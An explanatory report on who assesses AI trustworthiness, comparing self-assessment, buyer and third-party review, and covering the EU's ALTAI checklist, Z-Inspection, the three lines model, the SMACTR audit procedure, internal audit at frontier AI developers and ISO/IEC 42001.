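# Who assesses whether an AI system is trustworthy: self-assessment, outside review and oversight

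## What is assessed, and who can assess it

Assessing an AI system's trustworthiness means checking whether it has the properties people need before they rely on it. People in the field call these properties trustworthiness criteria. The usual ones are safety, robustness, fairness, privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability, and an expert group of the European Commission has its own list of seven. Companies that build AI systems make claims about them, as do the employers, banks and government departments that use them. Most laws and guidelines leave the organisation that made a claim to check it. Other arrangements involve a customer, a hired auditor, a certifier, a government institute or a researcher with no tie to the company.

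### Turning a criterion into a test

The criteria are separate properties, although people mix them up in everyday speech. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats a system as safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Security means keeping unauthorised people from reading, altering or blocking the system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a penetration test measures security, so a good result is no evidence of safety.

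To assess fairness, an assessor must first turn it into a question with an answer, a document with specified contents, or a test with a result. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the question might be whether the developer looked for differences between men and women before selling it, and the document might be a record of whose CVs the model learned from. A test is harder to define because it requires choosing what fairness means. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified, and the tool selects all the qualified applicants and nobody else. The tool passes a test that compares qualified men with qualified women, but fails one that requires equal selection rates, because it selects 50% of the men and 25% of the women. Both results also depend on who decided which applicants were qualified.

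*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is guidance by government testers from ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. It tells evaluators to write a precise operational definition of what they are measuring, and to note what it leaves out, before they run any tests. Its example is hiring. An employer afraid of missing strong candidates will want high recall (the share of strong candidates that the tool lets through), while one swamped with applications may prefer high precision (the share of those let through who are strong). Whoever chooses the measure therefore determines much of the result before testing begins.

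### The developer and the deployer

When an employer uses a CV-screening tool built by another firm, that firm is the developer (the EU AI Act calls it the provider) and the employer is the deployer. The developer knows what data went into the tool, which tests it ran, which ones went badly, and what changed in the last update. The employer usually knows none of that, but it does know what the job demands, who applies, whether its recruiters ever open a CV that the tool ranked low, and how the people it hired turned out. A developer with hundreds of customers sees very little of this. A fairness problem can come from the developer, the employer, or a mismatch between them, such as when the developer tests on one population of applicants and the employer recruits from another.

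No study covers this exact pair, but *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split for foundation models, the general models on which other firms build products. Only the developer of such a model can report with authority on where the data came from, what the model cost or who did the content moderation. Testing a finished product in its setting takes knowledge of that setting, which the model's developer often lacks. If the CV tool runs on another company's model, the tool's developer may know little more about that model than the employer does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an audit of a firm that builds on another company's model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

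### First, second and third parties

*Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets out the standard vocabulary. A first-party assessment, or self-assessment, is one that an organisation carries out on something it provides. It is still first-party if the organisation brings in a consultant who works under its control. A second-party assessment comes from somebody with a user's interest in the thing, typically a buyer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives the example of a public body that checks an AI product for bias as part of procurement. ISO and IEC also put consumer groups and some regulators in this class, on the ground that they represent users. A third-party assessment comes from an organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing.

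A deployer can therefore carry out two kinds of assessment. The employer makes a second-party assessment when it checks the vendor's tool before buying it, and a self-assessment when it checks its own hiring process, which now includes the tool.

Writers on AI do not use these labels consistently. For example, an audit firm that the developer chooses and pays but does not control is a third party under the ISO/IEC definition and in *Outsider Oversight*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls such a firm an "external" auditor and reserves "third party" for those whom the audited organisation did not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist. *AI auditing* (2024) classes the firm as an *internal* auditor because it has a contract with the organisation it audits. The ISO/IEC sense is the conventional one. Its drawback is that a "third-party audit" may be one that the developer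 commissioned, paid for and can keep to itself.

An audit is a systematic check against criteria stated beforehand, and it ends in a recorded finding. Any of the three parties can carry one out. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how AI components work together in a larger system and found that most had no external, independent auditor, and that over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. About two-thirds of those audits were concepts or proposals, so the result is better evidence about a young literature than about what companies do.

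After the check, somebody may issue a formal statement that the requirements are met. ISO and IEC call it a declaration if the first party issues it and certification if a third party does. Accreditation is a statement by another third party, an accreditation body, that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Neither certification nor accreditation is a legal guarantee. According to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), certification is most familiar from standards for managing quality or environmental impact, and a certificate of that kind covers the organisation's procedures, not any one product.

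### For and against self-assessment

The best argument for self-assessment is that providers know their own systems. Even *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which argues for bringing outsiders into EU audits, grants that providers are usually best placed to understand and assess them. Internal teams can also start before outsiders do, examining source code and training data during development, when faults are easy to fix. Most of the purposes of internal audit listed in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) are of this kind: quality control, repeated improvement, and compliance checks before a regulator gets involved.

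Outside audits also take money and time. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an outside audit of a leading AI company at the level of today's best practice would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take from several weeks to a few months. The next level up might cost $1 million or more, and the most demanding audits might cost several million a year. A CV-screening tool would presumably cost far less to audit. But for any product that changes often, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, whereas an internal team can rerun its tests with each update.

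But self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether its product is safe enough to sell also wants to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early so the product launches on time. Even honest reviewers can miss problems in their own work, because they share the assumptions that went into it, and a close-knit team tends to talk itself out of its doubts. The company also chooses the tests, so it can run them all competently and still leave out one that its product would fail. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

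In the nearest thing to a measurement, Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers published with their models against 248 sources that appeared after release, nearly all from third parties, on seven topics including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it was declining. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and more rigorously. However, the study measured only what developers published, and developers may test for bias without publishing the results. The comparison of rigour also favours third parties, because the literature search for their work kept only peer-reviewed papers, while the developers' material included blog posts and press releases. Neither problem affects the study's interviews, in which developers said that reporting on these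 topics got low priority unless it helped sell the product or a rule required it.

Outsiders also have no way to tell a careful self-assessment from a careless one, which is why the large developers themselves see some use for third parties. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI companies, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, and outsiders confirm or supplement their work "where appropriate". This improves on self-assessment alone, but the internal team still does the main assessment.

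### Five parts of independence

ISO and IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another organisation. In practice, a developer can have power over an assessor in at least five ways, and an assessor who is free of one may still be subject to another.

A company that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues note that this freedom has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

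Paying an auditor a fee that depends on the result is plainly unacceptable, but a flat fee can also bias the auditor, who may hope for next year's contract. In other fields, auditors treat a client as a possible threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their annual fees. With so few leading AI developers, a specialist auditor might find it hard to stay under such a limit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* similarly notes that many assessors are small organisations that easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate.

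An auditor who can only type questions into the finished product learns less than one who can inspect the model's internals, try a version without its safeguards, read incident reports and interview staff. Assessors who are more independent of the developer tend to get less of this access. A firm the developer hires gets access on the developer's terms. Researchers and advocacy groups without a contract choose their own targets and take no money from them, but *AI auditing* describes them as struggling to get information and exposed to retaliation when they publish.

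**Who decides the finding.** Deciding the finding includes choosing the tests and measures as well as reaching the verdict. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) shows that taking part in an evaluation can be far from deciding its finding. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, including the main testing and analysis, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Kenya's staff are credited as co-authors of the report, but this does not show that Kenya could have run the evaluation itself.

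Brundage and colleagues report that when an assessment draws on non-public information, developers can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether it is published. It is reasonable to let a company correct factual errors or remove trade secrets, but a company that can veto publication can keep unfavourable reports from the public.

Professional codes for auditors mostly treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, prefer a four-step scale based on who controls the auditor: self-review, review by a second team in the same reporting line, review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays, and review by an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. They place most of today's third-party audits of algorithms on the third step.

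### What twenty jurisdictions ask for

Schwab and colleagues provide the best count of how often governments ask for an outside evaluator. They read the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. None of the twenty is home to a developer of the most advanced models, so the United States and China are absent. The researchers counted a provision as an evaluation provision only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check something specific, so a bare duty to "audit annually" did not qualify. Each record generally covers one section of a document. For each record, they noted who performs the evaluation and, separately, whether the evaluator is the assessed party, an independent third party, a public authority or someone else.

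They found 136 such provisions in sixteen jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. The two groups overlap because some documents offer a choice, so fewer than thirty require an outside assessor. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The EU provision obliges developers of the most powerful models to carry out adversarial testing but does not require a third party.

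The independent checks that do appear mostly come from older fields of regulation. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates asks financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, as part of ordinary supplier management. Dubai's international financial centre has the most explicit scheme for third-party certification in the sample, and it relies on a data protection commissioner's existing power to accredit certifiers. Draft bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, following a model from finance and product standards. Outsiders generally become involved at certification, after development is over. Most of the provisions name a type of test but give no threshold for passing it, so whoever does the assessing must do much of the work of turning a criterion into a test.

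These are counts of provisions, so one long guidance document can add many records. New South Wales alone supplies 13 of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions. The sample leaves out rules about AI in general or a single use such as hiring, unless they connect to general-purpose models. A document's legal form also doesn't determine how people treat it. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

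## The EU expert group's self-assessment list

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* is probably the best-known voluntary self-assessment for AI. It is a questionnaire that a developer or deployer fills in about its own system. The European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, companies and civil society, in 2018. The group published the list in July 2020 as a document and a web tool.

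### From seven requirements to a questionnaire

The questions grew out of the Ethics Guidelines that the same group presented in April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a draft. As the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The group left the law to lawyers and worked from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these it derived seven requirements:

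- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and can supervise or overrule the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback if something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls its quality and who can use it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI, can get an explanation, and know its limits.
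- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and people with disabilities can use it.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation considers effects on society, the environment and future generations.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can get redress.

The Guidelines ended with a first version of the list, which went through a public pilot from 26 June to 1 December 2019. According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the web page that announced the final version, more than 350 stakeholders took part. They could fill in a questionnaire, with separate versions for technical people and everyone else, or post comments and good practices on the AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. The group also drew on in-depth interviews with fifty companies.

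The feedback concerned how feasible the list was to complete, what it covered, how it was organised, and how it related to existing rules. The High-Level Expert Group on AI responded with a shorter list. It reworded questions to make them easier to understand, cut overlaps, and removed adjectives that readers could interpret differently. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations and let users skip questions that an earlier answer had made irrelevant. *Progressing Towards Responsible AI* (2020), by researchers who took part in the pilot, also concluded from the interviews that companies needed tools and procedures for meeting the requirements, which better questions only partly provide.

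### Fairness, from principle to action

Fairness is both one of the four principles and part of the fifth requirement. The questions under that requirement cover unfair bias, accessibility and stakeholder participation. One question on bias is "Did you test for specific target groups or problematic use cases?" Several others concern the definition of fairness, including "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" Other questions cover whether the organisation consulted the communities affected and whether it has a way to measure fairness as it defines it.

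In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) answered the questionnaire for SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. SMIRK was a real project, but the researchers invented an owner, "Company X", to give the answers. Company X defines fairness as the absence of unwanted bias that gives privileged groups a systematic advantage. On that basis, it plans to collect training images that reflect the EU's population, consult groups representing older people, wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children, and test the model with a software toolkit for detecting bias. Drivers can report bias through the carmaker. These are an imaginary company's plans, and the researchers did not measure whether SMIRK detects wheelchair users as reliably as other pedestrians.

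Borg and colleagues complain that the list requires a definition of fairness without proposing any. The CV-screening tool from the previous section, for example, passed one test of fairness and failed another. Its developer could consider both definitions, choose the one that the tool passes, consult some applicants, calculate the chosen measure, and truthfully answer yes to every question about the definition. Another developer could do the same with the opposite definition and a very different tool. A job applicant who read the answers would learn that each developer had followed a procedure, but not which kind of fairness to expect.

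### Who does the work

The 2019 Guidelines included a table that divided the work among the parts of an organisation:

| Part of the organisation | Its task |
|---|---|
| Board and senior management | Discuss whether to develop, buy or use AI systems, and decide what to do when others raise serious concerns |
| Compliance, legal or corporate responsibility | Monitor the use of the list and keep internal AI policies in line with the law |
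| Product development | Apply the list to products and services and record the results |
| Quality assurance | Check the results and take unsatisfactory ones to a higher level |
| Human resources | Find the right mix of skills and backgrounds, and arrange training |
| Procurement | Include a check of trustworthiness when buying AI |
| Daily operations | Use the list in ordinary project work and document what comes of it |

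Quality assurance provides a second check on what product development has recorded, but both report to the same management, which also approves the product. This arrangement reaches at most the second step on Ghanem and Al-Bander's four-step scale.

The 2020 list has no such table. It recommends a multidisciplinary team, from inside or outside the organisation, and gives examples of who might join: designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, legal staff, managers, and the front-line staff who will work with the system. The examples do not include the people the system is used to assess, such as job applicants. Separate questions cover their involvement, including one on whether the organisation has considered a way for the widest range of stakeholders to take part in the design.

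### What is missing

ALTAI has no pass mark, and an organisation can leave out questions or add its own. The organisation does not have to show its answers to anyone or have them checked by outsiders, and a bad result does not stop it from selling or using the system. The expert group sets the criteria, and the organisation pays for the assessment, carries it out, reads the result and decides what to do about it. The group says it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

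The list includes questions about outside scrutiny, such as whether independent third parties can audit the system and whether the organisation has considered an ethics review board. An organisation can answer no and carry on. Company X, for example, has no ethics board and answered that it closely follows discussions in the car industry.

These gaps are reasonable in a tool for reflection, which is how the expert group describes ALTAI. They become a problem when somebody else wants to rely on the result, and the web tool encourages this by presenting scores on a spider diagram, with one axis for each requirement, alongside a list of recommended steps. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) reviewed the tool in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* and could not tell how it weights each question or processes free-text answers. According to a notice on the High-Level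 Expert Group on AI's site, the tool is a prototype and users are discouraged from entering personal information or intellectual property, so a company may be unable to describe a commercial product fully.

The review's most serious criticism is that the scores ignore risk. A system that allocates seats on an aeroplane faces the same standard as one that helps to fly it. The list includes questions about how severe the consequences of a fault could be, but Radclyffe and colleagues found no weighting for risk in the assessment. An organisation is also meant to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination and data protection, before starting on ALTAI, yet a system that failed that assessment could still score well. A start-up isn't told what score would be respectable for a firm of its size, so it has a reason to keep a low score private.

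The same reviewers are nonetheless enthusiastic about ALTAI. They say it is cheap and easy to run, moves the discussion from principles to procedures, and gives organisations somewhere to start. They also argue that it protects a company's reputation when something fails. A company with a low score can say it knew about the weakness and was working on it, and one with a high score can say it had done everything people could reasonably expect. The second defence is weak when the company scored itself, and the reviewers themselves argue that "one does not mark one's own homework" and want independent auditors.

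### What happened when researchers used it

Borg and colleagues found most of the questions relevant to a braking system. They set aside those about communicating with the driver because the carmaker designs the dashboard. They also set aside the whole requirement on society and the environment, because the system's effects there are marginal and a supplier cannot deal with the larger effects alone. Each decision is defensible, but nothing in ALTAI ensures that the carmaker answers the questions the supplier leaves to it.

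They also found that the accountability questions largely repeated those on safety and transparency, even after the list was shortened in the pilot. The safety and security certification that the car industry already uses would cover most of the work, and Company X's outside auditors come from that certification process. ALTAI would add more for a developer in a less regulated industry, but fewer outsiders would be available to check the answers.

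Stahl and Leach (2022), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, tried the list on a much larger scale. They belonged to the ethics group of the Human Brain Project, a ten-year research programme with more than 500 people and over €400 million in EU funding. In January 2021 an ethics review required the project to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness, so they turned ALTAI into an online survey. Of the 115 people whose responses they analysed, 75 said they did not work with AI, and another 26 said their AI was not "significant", meaning designed to interact with people in a way that may affect them or society. Only the remaining 14 went on to the questions about ethics.

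Eight of the 14 respondents thought that faults, attacks or misuse could make their system harmful, and four thought that their training data might be biased or lack diversity. Their countermeasures were less convincing. One respondent said that the data were biased towards certain regions but that this raised no issue of diversity or discrimination. Several replied that any effects would depend on the application, which somebody else might build later. One wrote "not at all" when asked how ethics had been considered in developing the system, because the team was only training a neural network.

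Stahl and Leach concluded that the researchers knew the main ethical concerns but often failed to connect them with their own work. Each researcher also used the screening questions to decide whether the work needed scrutiny, and 101 of the 115 decided it did not. Some of this may be due to the survey, which went to individuals, used altered questions, and did not follow a separate assessment of fundamental rights. A multidisciplinary team, which ALTAI recommends, might have challenged the answer about regional bias.

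Other users have been more positive. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports that partners in SHAPES, an EU project on technology for older people, called the tool reliable and easy to use. This does not show whether their systems became more trustworthy. In *The ALTAI checklist as a tool to assess ethical and legal implications*, Fedele, Punzi and Tramacere (2024) apply the list to AI in education and argue for using it throughout a system's life. They want developers to keep monitoring sensitive features in the data and to survey users about their responses to the system.

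Several teams found the questions too general to use on their own. Borg and colleagues ask for versions tailored to each industry and stage of development. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, which describes an ALTAI session on a hospital tool, makes a similar request and notes that developers can struggle to explain in plain language how their system works. Gavornik, Podrouzek and colleagues, in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, would keep ALTAI as the core of an ethics assessment but add an analysis of who is affected, a map of where the data go, and a process for managing risks.

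### Z-Inspection

Z-Inspection uses the same seven requirements, but an outside team from several disciplines assesses the system together with its owner. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) credits the method to Zicari and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021, and describes three phases. In the Set Up phase, the participants establish the framework for the assessment. In Assess, they identify ethical, technical and legal issues, and in Resolve, they address those issues and make recommendations. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) adds that the team analyses claims about the system and the evidence for them, then maps the problems it finds to ethical principles.

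This examination of evidence is the main improvement on a questionnaire. If the developer of the CV tool said it had tested for bias, a Z-Inspection team could look at the test, and a lawyer or recruiter on the team could question the definition of fairness behind it. The team also decides which issues matter most in each case. *Auditing of AI* (2024) reports that Vetter and colleagues described applications in health care and environmental monitoring, where the method gave experts from different backgrounds a structured way to reach agreement.

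The outsiders still depend on the owner's cooperation and can only make recommendations. They may also become part of the project. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a team used Z-Inspection during the design of a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic risk scores. The aim was to help the people involved check their early decisions against the EU framework. Advice is most useful at that stage, but people who have helped shape a system are less independent if they later judge it.

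There is little evidence that Z-Inspection works. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) reports that the method brought health-care systems closer to ethical principles and increased stakeholders' trust, but its source is a 2022 publication led by Zicari, who introduced the method. The 2025 paper also recommends such assessments as preparation for the AI Act, the EU law that makes some requirements binding. They do not replace legal compliance, and Z-Inspection, like the Guidelines, does not cover the law in detail.

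### ALTAI in 2025 and 2026

ALTAI is still voluntary, and nobody has to register or publish a completed list, so most of the evidence about its use comes from research papers. EU funding is one reason researchers use it. Stahl and Leach report that the guidance for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, "strongly encouraged" applicants working with AI to use ALTAI to find and address risks. A funder that reads the answers can ask for better ones, which puts more outside pressure on applicants than the list does by itself.

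AI-PROGNOSIS, a Horizon Europe project, is developing models to predict the risk and progression of Parkinson's disease. In *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, Saad, Dias and colleagues (2026) mapped the seven requirements to stages of the project and asked ten of its developers and data scientists how important each part of the list was. Accuracy and privacy were in the top group, which scored between 7.1 and 8.4 out of ten after rescaling. Effects on work and skills scored 4.8 and effects on society 4.7, while the environment was treated as unrelated to the project. The opinions of ten colleagues are weak evidence about medical AI in general, and Saad and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Still, the braking-system researchers also set aside society and the environment, and in the Human Brain Project only three of the 14 thought their system could harm either one. Developers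 who decide which questions are relevant seem to drop those about people outside the project first.

The team also decides what to do about a low score. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports an ALTAI assessment of AgeX, a system that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. AgeX scored lowest on human agency and oversight and on societal and environmental well-being. To address the first, the developers added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy, which changes very little about how anyone supervises the system. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team of business and technical staff used the web tool to assess an industrial system, which scored lower on the same two requirements than on the others. The tool made no recommendations for either.

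Testing a system with users can reveal problems that ALTAI's questionnaire may miss. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes an X-ray system whose interface met ALTAI's requirement on human agency and oversight because it clearly told users that they were looking at the output of an AI model. But when radiologists and other specialists rated how far they trusted the system's diagnoses and explanations, they did not fully trust the model. The developers judged it unfit for real use and sent it back to the first phase of development.

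*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* makes the answers easier to check by pairing ALTAI's requirements with examples of evidence. For human oversight, a developer could show the training materials for users and the controls that let a clinician overrule the system. For robustness, it could provide penetration test reports and stress test results. An outside reviewer could examine this evidence if the developer chose to share it.

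## Internal audit and certified management systems

When an organisation fills in ALTAI, the people who built the system often also decide whether it is good enough. Many large companies, especially banks, separate these two jobs by having employees who report to a different boss check the builders' work. An AI developer can do the same, and can also pay an outside body to certify that its procedures for managing AI meet an international standard.

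### The three lines model

The three lines model divides responsibility for risk among three groups of employees. The first line makes the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line, risk and compliance staff, gives specialist help and challenges the first line's decisions. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors instead of to management.

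Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes who would fill each line at an AI company. The first line consists of research leads, product managers, and the executive above them in charge of research or product development. The second consists of the risk management team and the legal and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole process. Lawyers belong in the second line if they only advise, and in the first if they are themselves responsible for compliance. Schuett would mostly leave safety and ethics teams out of the second line because they rarely see risk management as their job.

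The third line is a team under a chief audit executive. Its main audience is the board's audit committee, whose members mostly work part-time and depend on what the company's executives tell them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that the team gives the board a second source of information. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report.

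At the company developing the CV-screening tool, for example, a product manager would have the tool tested for bias. A compliance officer might ask why the test left out older applicants. An internal auditor would then check whether such objections lead to changes, and tell the board if they do not. This auditor falls between the second and third steps on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence, because the auditor does not report to management but is still paid by the company.

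Many writers on AI use "internal audit" more loosely, for any audit by a company's own staff. Such an audit can cover a single model and stay within the product team, so a company that says it audits its AI internally may have no third line.

The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% for financial institutions. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. There is somewhat more evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, although their perceptions may not have been accurate.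 The model failed to prevent past scandals and crises, perhaps because companies implemented it badly.

Its critics explain such failures in several ways. The first line often earns more by taking risks than by reducing them. The second line may work too closely with the first, lack the skill to challenge it, or see only what the first line chooses to show. Extra layers also take time and can create false confidence, since "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett treats these as reasons to set the model up carefully rather than reject it. The lack of skill is probably the hardest problem for an AI developer to fix, because few people understand both auditing and advanced models.

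### The SMACTR procedure

The three lines model specifies who checks, but auditors also need a method. Schuett notes that the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, proposed a framework for auditing AI in 2017 and 2018. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a procedure for auditing a product throughout its development. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, and they drew on aviation, medical devices and finance. They named the procedure SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A dedicated team of employees completes the stages before launch and judges the system against the company's own declared principles.

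The main example is an imaginary consultancy whose client wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles. The consultancy's five principles are transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy.

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could affect. The product team gives them its requirements document and confirms which principles apply. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use, with help from independent experts and people from marginalised groups. They also write a social impact assessment. For the smile detector, the worst they foresee is that it will inconvenience or exclude some customers.

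In the mapping stage, the auditors map the development process and the people involved, recording who built which part. They interview the engineers and write a report on the interviews. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences. The smile detector now looks less harmless, because its failures would mostly affect autistic people and people from cultures with other norms about smiling.

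In artifact collection, the auditors gather the records that the product team should already have and produce a checklist of them. The two most important are a model card, which describes how the model was built and how it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes the training data. The smile detector's model card includes a warning against treating a smile as proof that somebody is happy. Its datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training set belong to people aged 45 or under. If a record is missing, the auditors can make the team write it. They can also write it themselves, but then they end up checking their own work.

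The auditors do most of their hands-on work in the testing stage, when they try inputs chosen to make the system fail. They record the results and draw up an ethical risk chart, which ranks each risk by likelihood and severity. The smile detector performs worse for some underrepresented groups, which threatens the principle of justice. It also handles images of faces, which threatens privacy.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and write a plan with the engineers to reduce the risks. For the photo booth, they might retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on, and tell customers how the company stores their pictures. The auditors put all the records into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, and summarise it in an audit report. The consultancy could then approve the product.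 For the second example, a tool that predicts child abuse, the same procedure might end with the company cancelling the project, because an error could split up a family or leave a child in danger.

SMACTR gives auditors much more to examine than a questionnaire does. But Raji and colleagues let the company decide which systems to audit and how similar the results for different groups must be before the product is acceptable. They expect engineers to ask the second question but do not answer it. They also accept that internal auditors share the company's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Both of their cases are invented, so they show how an audit could run but are not evidence that audits change products.

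### Internal audit at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Big technology companies have had internal audit departments for years, but Schuett observed in 2022 that these often neglected the risks of AI to society. Specialist AI developers seemed to have no such department. The later article reached a similar conclusion from public information about the developers of the most advanced models, but acknowledged that some might have undisclosed arrangements.

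The best evidence from 2025 covers companies' written commitments, not their practice. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' published policies for managing catastrophic risk. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest with 50%, and Anthropic and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, each scored 25%. A company whose audit department examines AI could still score zero if its policy doesn't mention this, and a high score doesn't prove that anyone carries out the audits.

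The second line was also weak: eight of the twelve companies scored zero on whether they have an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions on training and release and oversees the company's safety policy. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer belongs to the first line or the second. This matters because someone other than the person who approves a release needs to challenge the approval. On a different criterion, OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence about a model's dangers and makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

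The median company scored 20%, while a company that copied the best governance commitment of each of its rivals would score 75%. Developers could therefore improve a great deal by adopting what others have already promised.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, is one source of pressure for internal audit. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), signatories must assign responsibility for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't specify who does the assessing, so a company can comply without creating an internal audit department.

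Gomez and colleagues compare the options for a developer that wants an audit. Its auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and the results go out of date fastest. Auditing decision-making is cheaper, and the results stay valid for longer.

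A developer also has to choose between its own auditors and an outside firm. Its own staff know the company and can see secret material without taking it off the premises. However, auditors who come from the safety team may end up auditing controls they helped design, unless the company makes them wait first. An outside firm looks more independent but needs access to sensitive information, and it has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

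Timing audits is harder for AI developers than for banks. Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major new models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, about three would come out between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding quick reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance, when an incident or an unexpected new capability warrants one.

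As of December 2025, they found little evidence that any internal or external check covered a developer's whole organisation or its compliance with its own safety policy. There is even less public evidence about internal audit in 2026.

### ISO/IEC 42001

Certification brings an outsider into this internal process. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation directs its work with AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), the standard specifies requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving such a system.

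Developers and deployers can both use the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. An annex contains 38 controls, or specific measures for managing AI. The page *ISO/IEC 42001* by 365agents, a company that sells AI voice agents, lists the nine subjects they cover, including data, the life cycle of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. An organisation can leave out a control if it records a reason.

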